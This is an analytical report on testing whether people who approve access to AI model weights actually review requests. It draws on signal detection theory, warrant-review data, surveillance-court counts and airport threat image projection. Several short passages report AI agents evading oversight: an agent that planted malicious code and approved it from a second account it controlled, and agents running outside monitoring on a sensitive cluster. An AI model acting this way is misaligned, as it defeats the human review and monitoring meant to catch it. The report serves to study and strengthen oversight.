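# Testing Whether Approvers Scrutinize Requests by Seeding Deliberately Bad Ones

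## Approvals for access to model weights, and what it means to review one

A seeded-request test checks whether the people who approve sensitive actions examine what they approve. Testers write a request that an approver following the organization's own rules would refuse, and put it in the normal queue among genuine ones. They record whether the approver refuses it, and approval grants nothing. Airport security services similarly add stored images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of real bags. Any organization that requires a second person's consent, such as for a large payment or a change to critical software, could use the method. That includes the companies that build the most capable AI models, at least two of which list such consent among their safeguards on the files that make up a model.

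Those files contain the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that a fairly short program combines with a user's text to compute a reply. Training sets these numbers at great expense, and anyone who copies them and finds enough hardware can run the model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a thief could run the model on outside machines, without the company's monitoring and safeguards, and have the long exchanges with it that Anthropic thought most likely to help someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

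Nobody can reverse a theft of model weights. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a company document, describes an April 2026 incident in which contractors at data-labeling firms got hold of a key to Anthropic's models. For roughly two weeks, they could reach one that the company had not generally released. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, because a company can cancel a key, which it cannot do with a copy of the weights. According to the US agency NTIA, developers who deliberately publish weights cannot withdraw access later, and people who have downloaded a copy can pass it on even after hosting sites take it down. A stolen copy is no easier to recall, and the owner may not even know it exists, since, as the trade publication SecurityWeek noted, an intruder can take the weights and leave the original file unaltered.

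A company can keep a model's weights on a few secured servers, which makes it practical to require one person's approval before another gets access. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, contrast weights with the ideas behind a model, which are spread across code, documents and conversations and so leak through many small channels.

### From request to log entry

Most people who ask for access have ordinary reasons. An engineer may need to move a new version of the model to the machines that serve customers. A researcher may want to load the weights and study what happens inside the model as it runs. The requester can also be software, such as a scheduled backup job.

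Anthropic argued in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) that nobody should have standing access to the systems where it develops and runs its models. An employee who needs access should ask a coworker, give a business justification and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic called this two-party control and cited older versions of it, including vaults that open only with two people's keys and multi-party review in manufacturing, food safety and finance. By May 2025 it had built the system for model weights. By the company's account, any employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, state a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

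An access request goes roughly as follows. A researcher who needs an unreleased model for an afternoon opens a request, confirms her identity with a security key, names the model and writes a sentence or two about why she wants it. The system sends the request to the eligible approvers, who do not include her. One of them opens it and either approves or refuses it. When the number of approvals reaches the required minimum, called the quorum, the system issues a temporary credential. Two-party control counts the requester as one of the parties, so its quorum is one approver. A stricter organization could require two approvers out of a group of five.

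The system logs the names of the requester and the approver, the times, the justification and the decision. The entry for a request that the approver studied for ten minutes may differ only by a timestamp from the entry for one he approved on his phone between meetings. An auditor can tell from the log that he approved the request, but not whether he checked anything.

### What RAND recommended and what the companies say

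The best-known public work on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published for RAND in 2024 after an interim version in 2023. According to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 ways to attack weights, estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and defines five security levels. RAND says AI companies could immediately reduce the number of people with authorized access to the weights, set up insider-threat programs, and bring in outside red teams (testers who attack with permission) to imitate the relevant attackers. Reducing access bears directly on approvals, because anyone with access could steal the weights or have their account taken over by a thief, and human approvers review requests from the people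 who still have it.

Anthropic has since said more than its competitors about that approval requirement, but still not much. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) has one sentence on it, which says that a second employee must approve requests for weights and other sensitive resources. A footnote says that the company removed some detail for public safety. The August report still includes two-party approval in a list of ten controls. According to rud.is, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, redacted them, and did not say which six, so an outside reader cannot tell whether approvals are among the controls with known weaknesses.

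OpenAI gives a briefer account. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, and gives multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples of such controls. An example in a list that OpenAI calls non-exhaustive is weaker than a commitment to require a second person for every access. The public record for Google DeepMind is more general still. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with eleven other company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that measures to keep weights from unauthorized people are common to them. A company can promise such measures without requiring anyone to approve access.

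No company reports in these statements how often its approvers refuse bad requests. Anthropic's newer goals concern other things. As of October 19, 2026, it aimed by July 2027 to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise the weights, and by January 2027 to build central records of its critical development work, which AI systems would search for worrying behavior by insiders. Better records would be useful, but an approval given without thought looks normal even in a good record.

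The statements are also narrower than they look about whom the approver is meant to stop. Anthropic's security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", a term it defines by access rather than skill. An insider is basic if he has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process weights, and sophisticated if he has permanent access or can request temporary access. Everyone entitled to file a request is therefore a sophisticated insider, however unskilled, and outside the standard's scope. Both 2026 risk reports keep the exclusion. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic had given reducing insider risk as one reason large technology companies use two-party control.

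The remaining case is an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. Anthropic cites this case when it explains the control, saying that it makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights. But an attacker who can file a request from a stolen account can also write a plausible justification, and an approver who agrees to everything will approve it. The quorum's value therefore depends on how well the approver reviews requests, even for this narrower purpose.

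### Scoring a review

Each review has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the request was good or bad and on what the approver did.

| | Approver refuses | Approver approves |
|---|---|---|
| Bad request | Hit | Miss |
| Good request | False alarm | Correct approval |

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a faint signal from noise. Its textbooks call the fourth outcome a "correct rejection", because the observer rightly rejects the idea that a signal is present. That name would be confusing for approvals, so this report uses "correct approval" instead. The hit rate H is the share of bad requests that the approver refuses, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate F is the share of good requests that the approver refuses.

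A hit rate is worth little alone, since an approver can reach 100% by refusing everyone. The usual remedy is to combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) = 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84, and z(0.05) is about −1.64. An approver who refuses 80% of bad requests and 5% of good ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. An approver who refuses 40% of requests at random has H = F = 0.40, so d′ is 0.

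The formula assumes that each request raises some amount of suspicion in the approver, that suspicion over good requests follows a bell curve, and that bad requests produce the same curve shifted upward by d′ standard deviations. The approver refuses whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. If he lowers the threshold, he refuses more good and bad requests, but the distance between the curves stays the same. Subtracting one z-value from the other removes the threshold and leaves that distance.

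d′ measures how well an approver tells good requests from bad ones, separately from how willing he is to refuse. A raw hit rate mixes the two. The random refuser catches 40% of bad requests but has a d′ of 0, while a careful but reluctant colleague who catches 35% and refuses only 1% of good requests has a d′ of about 1.9. Reluctance can also let many bad requests through. Suppose the approver with a d′ of 2.5 comes under pressure from impatient researchers and becomes willing to refuse only one good request in a thousand. His hit rate falls from 80% to a little over a quarter, though his ability to tell good from bad has not changed. An organization that saw only the fall might send him for training, when the actual problem is that the pressure has made him too reluctant to refuse.

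d′ is only an approximation. For convenience, it assumes that an approver's suspicion varies along two bell curves of equal width, but an approver who looks up a project code either finds it or doesn't. The formula also fails at extremes such as an approver who has never refused anything, because both rates are then zero and z(0) is minus infinity. Most importantly, d′ measures how well an approver detects one particular kind of bad request. The same person may spot expired projects reliably but miss stolen accounts.

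### What counts as a substantive review

Rates describe a series of decisions, so deciding whether a single approval was a real review requires a separate definition. One workable definition is that a review is substantive if its outcome would have been different had the request been bad in a way the approver could check. The test is whether the decision depended on the request, regardless of the approver's effort or good intentions.

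Whether a review is substantive depends on the kind of fault in question. For example, a project lead might approve a request within four seconds, having asked the researcher that morning to run the experiment and seen that the request names the model and cluster she expected. She would have noticed a different model at once, so her review of the model was substantive despite its speed. But if she never looks at how long access will last, she would also have approved a request for ninety days instead of one afternoon, so she did not review the duration.

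An approver may spend twenty minutes on a request for model weights without giving it a substantive review. Suppose he works in another department, can't see project records and doesn't know the requester. He reads the justification three times and finds it well written, but any competent liar could have written one like it, so he would have approved the request whether or not its purpose was genuine. The definition of a substantive review doesn't strictly cover this case, because he had no way to check the purpose for faults. The sensible reading is that a review is substantive only if the approver could check for at least one possible fault. The failure here lies with whoever designed the process and gave him nothing to check the justification against, and urging him to be more careful won't fix it.

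An approver who decides by coin flip will sometimes refuse a bad request. That refusal scores as a hit and makes the organization safer, but the coin would have landed the same way had the request been good. A single hit or a single approval therefore cannot show whether the review was substantive.

The hardest case is an approver who relies on a colleague, and the current definition gives the wrong answer for it. Suppose each request needs two approvals. Amira checks every request carefully, and Ben approves whatever she has approved. If a request were bad, Amira would refuse it, and Ben would have no approval to copy, so he would not approve it either. His decision therefore depends on the request, through hers, but the organization has received only one of the two reviews it asked for. To correct this, the definition should hold the other approvers' decisions fixed, so that Ben's review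 counts as substantive only if he would have refused a bad request that Amira had already approved. He would not have, so his review is not substantive. Relying on colleagues is often reasonable, and a rule that has one person review and another only witness could be a good one, as long as nobody counts it as two reviews.

A quorum can be useful even when nobody reviews requests in this sense, and people who defend a weak approval process often have these other benefits in mind.

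Authentication with a security key establishes who made a request and who approved it. It can succeed when the review fails, and it can also fail in a way that makes the review meaningless. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. In the most serious incident that rud.is recounts, an AI agent proposed a change with hidden malicious code to a real open-source project, then approved it from a second account that it also controlled. The project's page would have shown a proposal from one account and an approval from another.

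The log entry makes an approver accountable, because someone can later ask him why he agreed. But if a theft goes unnoticed, no one may ever have a reason to ask. Approvals can also deter theft, because an insider may give up her plan if she expects a colleague to read her request. This deterrent depends on what she believes about approvers, and it could last for years even if that belief is false. However, she is well placed to find out the truth, because she files honest requests every week and can see how quickly they come back and whether anyone asks her a question.

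### The argument for seeding

The case for planting bad requests has two premises and a conclusion.

Testing how well approvers review requests for access to model weights requires bad requests. A careful approver and a careless one will usually both approve a good request, and their log entries will match. Good requests do reveal the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good requests an approver refuses. But calculating d′ also requires the hit rate, the share of bad requests refused, which good requests cannot reveal. Organizations often look instead at how many requests their approvers refuse and how long they take. These figures are easy to collect, but neither is a hit rate.

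The second premise is that real bad requests are too rare, and too often undiscovered, to count. If one in a thousand requests is bad, a company with 2,000 requests a year would get two bad ones. An approver who catches only half of bad requests would still have a one in four chance of catching both. Even with a complete record of real cases, it would take many years to learn much about how well an approver catches bad requests.

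The record of bad requests will be incomplete in a way that makes approvers look better than they are. When an approver refuses a bad request, somebody usually looks into it and records a hit. When he approves one, the log shows an ordinary approval unless the miss is later discovered. The fewer misses the company discovers, the more its record overstates the hit rate. If the true hit rate is H and the company discovers a fraction q of the misses, the hit rate it sees is H / (H + (1 − H) × q). With a true hit rate of 50% and one miss in ten discovered, that is 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%.

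It is unknown whether q is really so low for weight access, because undetected cases can't be counted. Two other failures that rud.is draws from Anthropic's August report suggest caution. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's traffic with its human-feedback vendors ran without the filters that should have blocked dangerous biological content, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. In the other case, AI agents ran outside the company's monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Copying a set of weights deletes nothing, so it would not be discovered that way.

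An organization that wants to know its approvers' hit rate has to supply the bad requests itself. AI companies already accept this reasoning for software. Anthropic tested an automated monitor of its coding agents on planted attacks and reported that it caught 91% of 187 synthetic cases with subtle attacks, and all 37 cases in a simpler set from the UK institute. In everyday use, the same monitor raised about 10,000 alerts a week, but neither it nor the staff had found an action that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage that concerned the company. By that standard, nearly all of the alerts were false alarms, which is why a hit rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate.

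Anthropic describes the quality of human review without giving figures. Employees who use its coding agent see many of the agent's commands before they run and can stop them. The company judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly everything people see is harmless and they stop being careful. That is worrying for any approval queue in which almost every request is good. But it is only indirect evidence about weight access, where requests should be far fewer and the approver judges a colleague's purpose instead of a command from his own assistant.

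Even if both premises hold, a planted request measures only how approvers treat requests like it. If the testers' fakes are cruder than a real thief's requests, the hit rate will be too high. If they are so convincing that no approver could have caught them, the rate will be too low and won't show whether approvers are diligent. The argument also leaves open whether the measurement justifies deceiving colleagues.

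The main alternative to seeding bad requests is a blind second review, which involves no deception. An organization takes a sample of past requests, removes the original decisions, and gives them to an independent reviewer who has more time. Auditors use a similar practice called reperformance, in which they repeat a check to see whether they get the same result. The sample should include some refused requests so that the reviewer can't assume every request was approved. Because the requests are real, the organization doesn't have to make them realistic. The reviewer can also see what happened after the approval. If someone requested the weights to run an experiment and no experiment ran, that is a warning sign that nobody could have seen at the time of approval.

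Second review is especially good at finding requests that nobody could have reviewed properly. If the reviewer opens fifty approved requests and finds that twenty give only "research" as the justification, the organization learns that its approvers agreed to those twenty without grounds, even if all fifty requesters were honest. Thin justifications are common enough to count even where bad requests are too rare to count. The reviewer can also estimate the false-alarm rate by finding refused requests that should have been approved.

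Second review cannot measure the hit rate, which is the share of bad requests that approvers catch. If one request in a thousand were bad, a sample of 200 approved requests would contain a bad one less than a fifth of the time, even if the approvers had caught none. A clean sample is therefore the most likely result whether the approvers are excellent or useless. A forged justification that deceived the approver may also deceive the second reviewer, unless later records expose the requester. An organization that could use only one method, second review or planted requests, might sensibly begin with second review, because there is little point in testing whether approvers check a justification that contains nothing to check. Once requests do contain something checkable, planting bad ones can show whether anyone checks.

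## What rejection rates and review times can show

An organization that doubts its approvers' scrutiny can check its logs before planting bad requests. Rejection rates and review times are passive metrics, meaning they come from ordinary requests, so collecting them deceives nobody.

### Why the rejection rate hides the hit rate

An approver's refusals include the bad requests he catches and the good ones he turns down by mistake. Let p be the prevalence, the share of all requests that are bad. The bad requests he refuses are then a share pH of everything he sees, and the good ones he refuses are a share (1 − p)F. His rejection rate R is the sum:

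R = pH + (1 − p)F

Suppose one request in a thousand is bad and an approver wrongly refuses 2% of good requests. If he catches 90% of the bad ones, he refuses 2.09% of all requests (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02). If he catches only 10%, he refuses 2.01%. The two rejection rates differ by less than one refusal in 1,000 requests, even though he catches nine times as many bad requests in the first case.

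At 2,000 requests a year, that is about 42 refusals against 40, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about six. The company would need roughly 125,000 requests, or more than sixty years of them, before the gap reached two standard errors. Even then it would have to know F exactly. Solving the equation for the hit rate shows why:

H = (R − (1 − p)F) / p

Dividing by 0.001 multiplies any error in F by about a thousand. If a company thinks its approver wrongly refuses 2.00% of good requests and the true figure is 2.01%, it will misjudge his hit rate by ten percentage points. If the approver who catches 10% of bad requests also wrongly refuses 2.08% of good ones, his rejection rate is 2.09%, the same as his careful colleague's. In practice the company doesn't know p either, so it has one equation with three unknowns.

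When bad requests are this rare, an approver's rejection rate depends almost entirely on how often he rejects good ones. A rate of zero means that he approved every bad request he received, but he may not have received any.

The rejection rate becomes useful when the fault is common. If a fifth of requests omit an end date, and F is still 2%, an approver who catches 90% of these omissions will refuse 19.6% of requests, and one who catches 10% will refuse 3.6%. A few weeks of logs would be enough to tell the two approvers apart. A company can therefore use the rejection rate to learn whether its approvers notice common paperwork errors, but not whether they would notice a rare attempt at theft.

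### Three-minute warrants

Review times seem more informative than rejection rates because they appear to measure effort directly. The most complete data on them come from search warrants. To get a warrant, an American police officer usually writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and a judge decides whether it gives a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. The judge normally hears only from the officer, just as a person approving access to model weights normally hears only from the requester.

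Utah handles warrants through an online system that notifies the judge on call. The system records, to the second, when the judge opens the application and when she decides. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these timestamps in *Unwarranted Warrants?* to analyze 33,465 reviews by nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most (min:sec) | Median time (min:sec) |
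|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 |

Judges finished 3,684 reviews, over a tenth of the total, within a minute. They approved over 93% of applications on first submission and over 98% eventually. Those rates leave out applications that officers withdrew before a decision. According to a review of the study in the online law journal Jotwell, the rates fall to 89.9% and 97.0% when those applications are counted.

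Judges took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve one. In principle a denial should be quicker, because a judge can refuse once one required element is missing but must find them all to approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only when something looks wrong. Part of the gap may be time spent typing, since a judge who denies an application has to give a reason before the recorded review time ends.

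The median approved affidavit was 979 words long, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges probably read legal text faster than that, so the researchers also assumed speeds of up to 650 words a minute, at which a person is scanning for keywords. Many approvals took less time than reading the affidavit would take even at that speed. The researchers concluded that judges had skimmed, or had not finished, at least half of the affidavits they approved.

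Longer affidavits also did not take noticeably longer to approve. The correlation between length and time was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo took this as a sign of perfunctory reading. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few extreme values can dominate the usual kind of correlation. Even after the authors removed the seventeen longest reviews, the data included an approval that lasted 43 hours, presumably because somebody forgot about it. Length also became a statistically significant predictor of review time once they controlled for other factors. In support of de Figueiredo's reading, they saw no strong pattern between length and time when they plotted only the approvals that took ten minutes or less.

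Judges and academics who saw early results suggested innocent explanations for the fast approvals, and the authors tested several. Judges approved warrants for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, which are formulaic and urgent, in a median of 1:58. Excluding these warrants raised the median for approvals only to 3:11. Excluding resubmitted applications changed the median by three seconds, and excluding near-duplicate affidavits lowered it slightly. When the authors used software to count only the words describing the facts of the case, the correlation between word count and review time was 0.066.

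The authors acknowledge three limits in their data. Nobody knows how long a proper review of a warrant takes or what share of the applications deserved approval, so they had no baseline to compare the three minutes with. The state deletes the text of refused applications, so they could not see how those differed from approved ones. Their times are also upper bounds on reading time, because they include any time a judge spent editing the warrant or answering the phone. This last limit strengthens their case, since the true reading times can only have been shorter. The missing baseline is more serious, because three minutes may be enough for most applications, particularly as officers have good reason to submit only those they expect a judge to approve.

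De Figueiredo and colleagues had to read warrants to find actual mistakes. According to their appendix, they examined a random sample of 231 and another 40 that judges had approved within a minute. They found approved warrants that were unconstitutionally vague, contained uncorroborated evidence, or had important errors that the judge had missed. This second review produced the study's only direct evidence of bad decisions, and a company could review its own approvals the same way.

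### The surveillance court's two counts

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches for intelligence purposes. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that the government filed 254 final applications in 2025, of which 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified the proposed orders in eight of them. An outsider with only those numbers would suspect that the court approves applications without scrutinizing them.

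The department's report also includes the judiciary's count of 257 proposed applications. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. It therefore changed or denied at least part of 100 applications, or 39%.

The two counts differ because the Justice Department counts only final applications, while the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which compiles the judiciary's count, also includes proposals that the government abandoned after learning that the court would not grant them, and records them as denials. The government must normally submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. In that time the court can raise concerns, and the government can revise the application or drop it. The pattern was similar in 2024, when the court received 352 applications, denied none in full, denied 15 in part and modified several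 dozen more.

The Administrative Office counts only substantive modifications, such as shortening the period of surveillance, changing the description of the target or adding a duty to report back. It leaves out applications that the government improved after the court examined them, for instance by adding facts, so even 39% understates how often the review changed something.

A court can approve almost every application and still often change what was requested, as the surveillance court does. Utah's judges have a similar approval rate, and only the other records suggest that the two may work differently. It is not known what share of the applications they should refuse either of them catches, and some of the surveillance court's modifications may be routine.

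A company that controls access to model weights should therefore log more than approvals and refusals. Suppose a researcher asks for ninety days of access to run an afternoon's experiment, and the approver cuts it to one day. He has caught the fault, but if the log has only two outcomes, the request is recorded as an approval and he appears to have missed it. Or suppose he asks which project the work belongs to, and the researcher withdraws her request. A log of final decisions would not show the effect of his question, which may have worked better than a refusal, since she might have resubmitted a refused request with better wording.

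Some withdrawals have nothing to do with the approver, for example when an experiment is canceled. It helps to record whether the approver had opened the request before it was withdrawn, and whether he had asked anything.

Counting every modification, question and prompted withdrawal in R is fairer to approvers, but bad requests still contribute very little to R compared with good ones. The broader count does capture how approvers respond to common faults, such as excessive durations, for which a rate is informative.

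### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Coding agents now generate more approval data than any court. Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, can ask permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work, so the 97% approval rate doesn't simply reflect a habit of agreeing to everything.

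If dangerous commands are rare, the 97% can't show whether users would stop one. Anthropic tested this directly by seeding. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated checker that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

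The testers' rate of refusing harmless prompts is not public. If it matched ordinary users' 3%, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results while announcing that the automated checker would become the default for many users, so it had a commercial reason to want human review to look weak. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, which could have made them more careless than real users. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

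These figures should not be applied directly to approvals of access to model weights. An approver of weight access judges far fewer requests, each from a named colleague, and should do better than 13.6%. But nearly every request he sees is also good. The testers' early results are more relevant to him, because he rarely faces fifty requests in a row, but even the early rate was only 17%.

An approval rate can also leave out the requests that matter, as it does with Claude Code. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands through automatically. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. An AI company could have the same gap if its scheduled jobs hold standing permission to read the weights. Its approvers might have an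 excellent record on human requests but never see most of the access.

### What the logs are good for

Passive metrics are most useful for finding claimed reviews that could not have taken place. An approver who opened a 900-word request and approved it eleven seconds later did not read it. A long review time does not show that the approver read the request, because a request left open for twenty minutes may have been behind another window for most of that time.

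The reading test works less well for short requests. Many requests for model weights will have a justification of one or two sentences, and an average adult can read forty words in ten seconds. For those, it is better to log whether the approver opened the project record or experiment plan that the request cites. An approver who never does so either knows the projects already or is not checking them, and a manager can ask which. A review time too short for reading the request is also a reason to ask, but it doesn't prove that the approver failed to check.

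The software has to record when the approver first opened each request. Otherwise the log shows only the gap between filing and decision, which is mostly waiting. Utah recorded the opening time, and the warrant researchers knew of no other state that did. An organization should also keep the text of refused requests, which Utah did not.

Comparing approvers can reveal outliers if they see similar requests. Utah's judges took shifts, so colleagues in the same district should have received roughly the same mix over time. In the most extreme cases, one judge took nine or ten times as long to review a request as another in the same district, and a few had a median review time of about one minute. Some judges approved nearly everything, while others approved less than 80%. Differences that large need an explanation, but they don't show which judge is right.

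Such comparisons are unreliable when approvers have handled few requests, as will usually be the case for weight access. Suppose approvers normally refuse 2% of requests. An approver who has handled forty has about a 45% chance of having refused none, so a record without refusals is little evidence of carelessness. After 200 requests the chance is under 2%, and such a record is worth investigating. De Figueiredo and colleagues left out judges with fewer than thirty approvals when they compared review times. Thirty would be far too few for comparing rejection rates this low.

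Trends are useful because they compare an approver with his own past. If his median time drops from four minutes to forty seconds in the month after his team takes over another department's requests, he may be overloaded. Workload is also worth tracking. Utah's warrant applications, for example, rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in early 2020. A falling rejection rate is harder to interpret. Approvers may have become lax, or requesters may have learned what approvers refuse and stopped asking for it, as they should under a good review process.

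### When a metric becomes a target

All of these figures become less informative once approvers know that they will be judged on the numbers. If a company expected approvers to refuse 5% of requests, an approver could refuse one in twenty at random, which would delay a lot of honest work and stop almost no fraud. He could also refuse requests over trivial wording, then approve them an hour later. He would look strict if the company counted first submissions, but counting final outcomes would show that he had stopped nothing.

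A company can also push the rejection rate down. If it criticizes approvers for holding up research, they can avoid recording refusals by quietly asking colleagues to withdraw doubtful requests. That could be good reviewing, but the log would not show it.

Review time is even easier to fake, because an approver can just leave the window open. A mandatory two-minute wait before the approval button works would make reviews longer without ensuring that anyone reads the request. If an auditor compared review time with request length, approvers could leave longer requests open for longer. Requesters could also write justifications short enough to plausibly read in six seconds, which would make the figures look better and leave approvers less to check.

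Counts of modifications and questions can also be gamed. A researcher who knows that approvers like to trim requests can ask for ten days when she needs five. The approver cuts the request to five, and the log records a substantive change. An approver can also send every requester the same question, such as whether the project name is correct. Reading a sample of the questions and changes would expose most of this, but it would take someone's time.

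Comparisons between approvers can do harm even when nobody cheats. If a company shows its approvers how they rank, the fast ones may slow down a little and the slow ones may speed up, until nobody stands out. The slowest approver may also be the only one who opens the project records, and a manager who sees her as a bottleneck might press her to work like everyone else.

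## Threat image projection in airport screening

Airport screeners, the officers who read X-ray images of baggage, pull many bags aside because of a large bottle of water or a laptop that should have had its own tray. The share of bags they reject is therefore a poor guide to whether they would notice a bomb. Many airports instead use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs to the images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed four years of these records from one European airport, covering more than a million planted images.

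### What happens at the checkpoint

The process starts with a library of images. The airport in the study had two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 images. About 600 in each library showed homemade bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each item appeared in four images taken from different angles.

The software randomly picks some of the bags passing through the machine, usually 1% to 4%, and merges a stored threat image into the X-ray of each at a random position. The screener gets no warning and presses a button whenever he suspects a prohibited item.

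If the screener presses the button on a bag with a projection, he immediately sees a message that he has found a planted image. The software then removes the image and he examines the bag again, since the passenger could still be carrying a real weapon. If he presses the button on a bag without a projection, he sees a message that nothing was planted, and staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If he lets a projection through, he sees a message that he missed it.

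Each screener logs in under his own name, so the airport can calculate his hit rate on the projections. Airports and authorities often total the results every six months. A screener whose hit rate falls below a set threshold often has to retrain and recertify before he can read X-rays again. Some airports also reward or penalize screeners according to their scores.

The software gives screeners practice as well as a score. It shows them threats more often, which matters because people tend to miss things they seldom see, and it gives them feedback that ordinary work almost never provides.

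### The EU rules

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998 sets out how TIP must work. As adopted in 2015, it forbids any sign, before the feedback message, that a projection is coming or has appeared. The message must stay on the screen until the screener clears it. Each screener must use a unique identifier, and the system must keep individual results for at least 12 months. The national authority must regularly check that the projections are realistic and the libraries up to date.

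The regulation also requires screeners to complete at least six hours of image-recognition training and testing every six months. On-the-job practice with TIP can replace this if the library has at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. The libraries in the 2025 study were far smaller, but these minimums apply only when TIP replaces training.

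Buser and colleagues write that the EU requires additional training for screeners who score below a certain threshold. The regulation's points on TIP and on recurrent training do not specify this threshold, although they refer to a separate Commission decision for further technical requirements. Screeners who operate X-ray machines must also recertify at least every three years, through a process that must include a standard image test and an evaluation of their performance at work.

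A consolidated text from the European Commission (2023) lists about a dozen acts amending the regulation since 2015. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) made further changes, which it describes as minor. An airport should check the current text before relying on the figures above.

### Planted items and planted bags

The regulation allows two kinds of planted image. A fictional threat image shows only the item, such as a gun, and the software merges it into the X-ray of a passenger's bag during screening. A combined threat image shows a whole bag with the item inside. Staff prepare it in advance, and the software displays it between images of real bags.

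Screeners at passenger checkpoints normally get projected items because they sit beside the machine and would recognize a test if the X-ray showed a bag that isn't on the belt. Screeners of checked baggage often work out of sight of the bags, so airports can test them with whole-bag images. EU rules allow whole-bag images only when screeners can't see the bags. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a newer arrangement in which screeners read images of cabin bags in a remote room, which could make whole-bag images practical there too.

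The choice of image determines whether an airport can measure false alarms. With whole-bag images, it can include prepared bags that it knows are harmless. Any alarm on one of them is false, and the system can also count the harmless bags that the screener correctly passes. With projected items, the only bags without a planted threat belong to real passengers. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, pointed out that a screener who raises an alarm on one of these bags may be wrong or may have found a real knife, and the software records both the same way. The cabin systems they studied also kept no record of correctly passed bags, so that number had to be estimated.

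A TIP score from a passenger checkpoint is usually only a hit rate, which a screener can raise by flagging more bags. Among the 333 cabin screeners in the 2005 study, the alarm rate on bags without a projection ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of those alarms were justified, but the range is wide enough that it is risky to treat two screeners with the same hit rate as equally good.

Even with both rates, d′ may be the wrong way to combine them, because it assumes that suspicion varies equally over good and bad cases. According to Buser, several studies of X-ray inspection have cast doubt on this assumption and found that suspicion varies more over bags that contain a threat. Researchers have therefore used a related measure, d_a, which allows the two spreads to differ. In these studies, the spread for harmless bags was about 0.6 times the spread for bags with a threat.

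In the earlier example of an approver who becomes reluctant to refuse, his hit rate falls from 80% to about 27% if the curves are equally wide, but only to about 49% if the ratio of their widths is 0.6. The drop is smaller in the second case because some bad requests are so suspicious that even a very reluctant approver refuses them. Nobody has measured this ratio for requests for model weights.

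### How many projections make a fair score

A screener's hit rate depends partly on luck, because the software selects threat images at random and a bomb behind a laptop is harder to spot than a gun alone in a tray. An airport should know how much of a screener's score comes from ability before sending them to retrain.

Psychologists call this property reliability. They treat each person's observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error, and define reliability as

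Reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

At a reliability of 0.7, real differences between people account for 70% of the variation in their scores, and error accounts for the rest. Buser and colleagues cite the usual advice that 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for an individual, its reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

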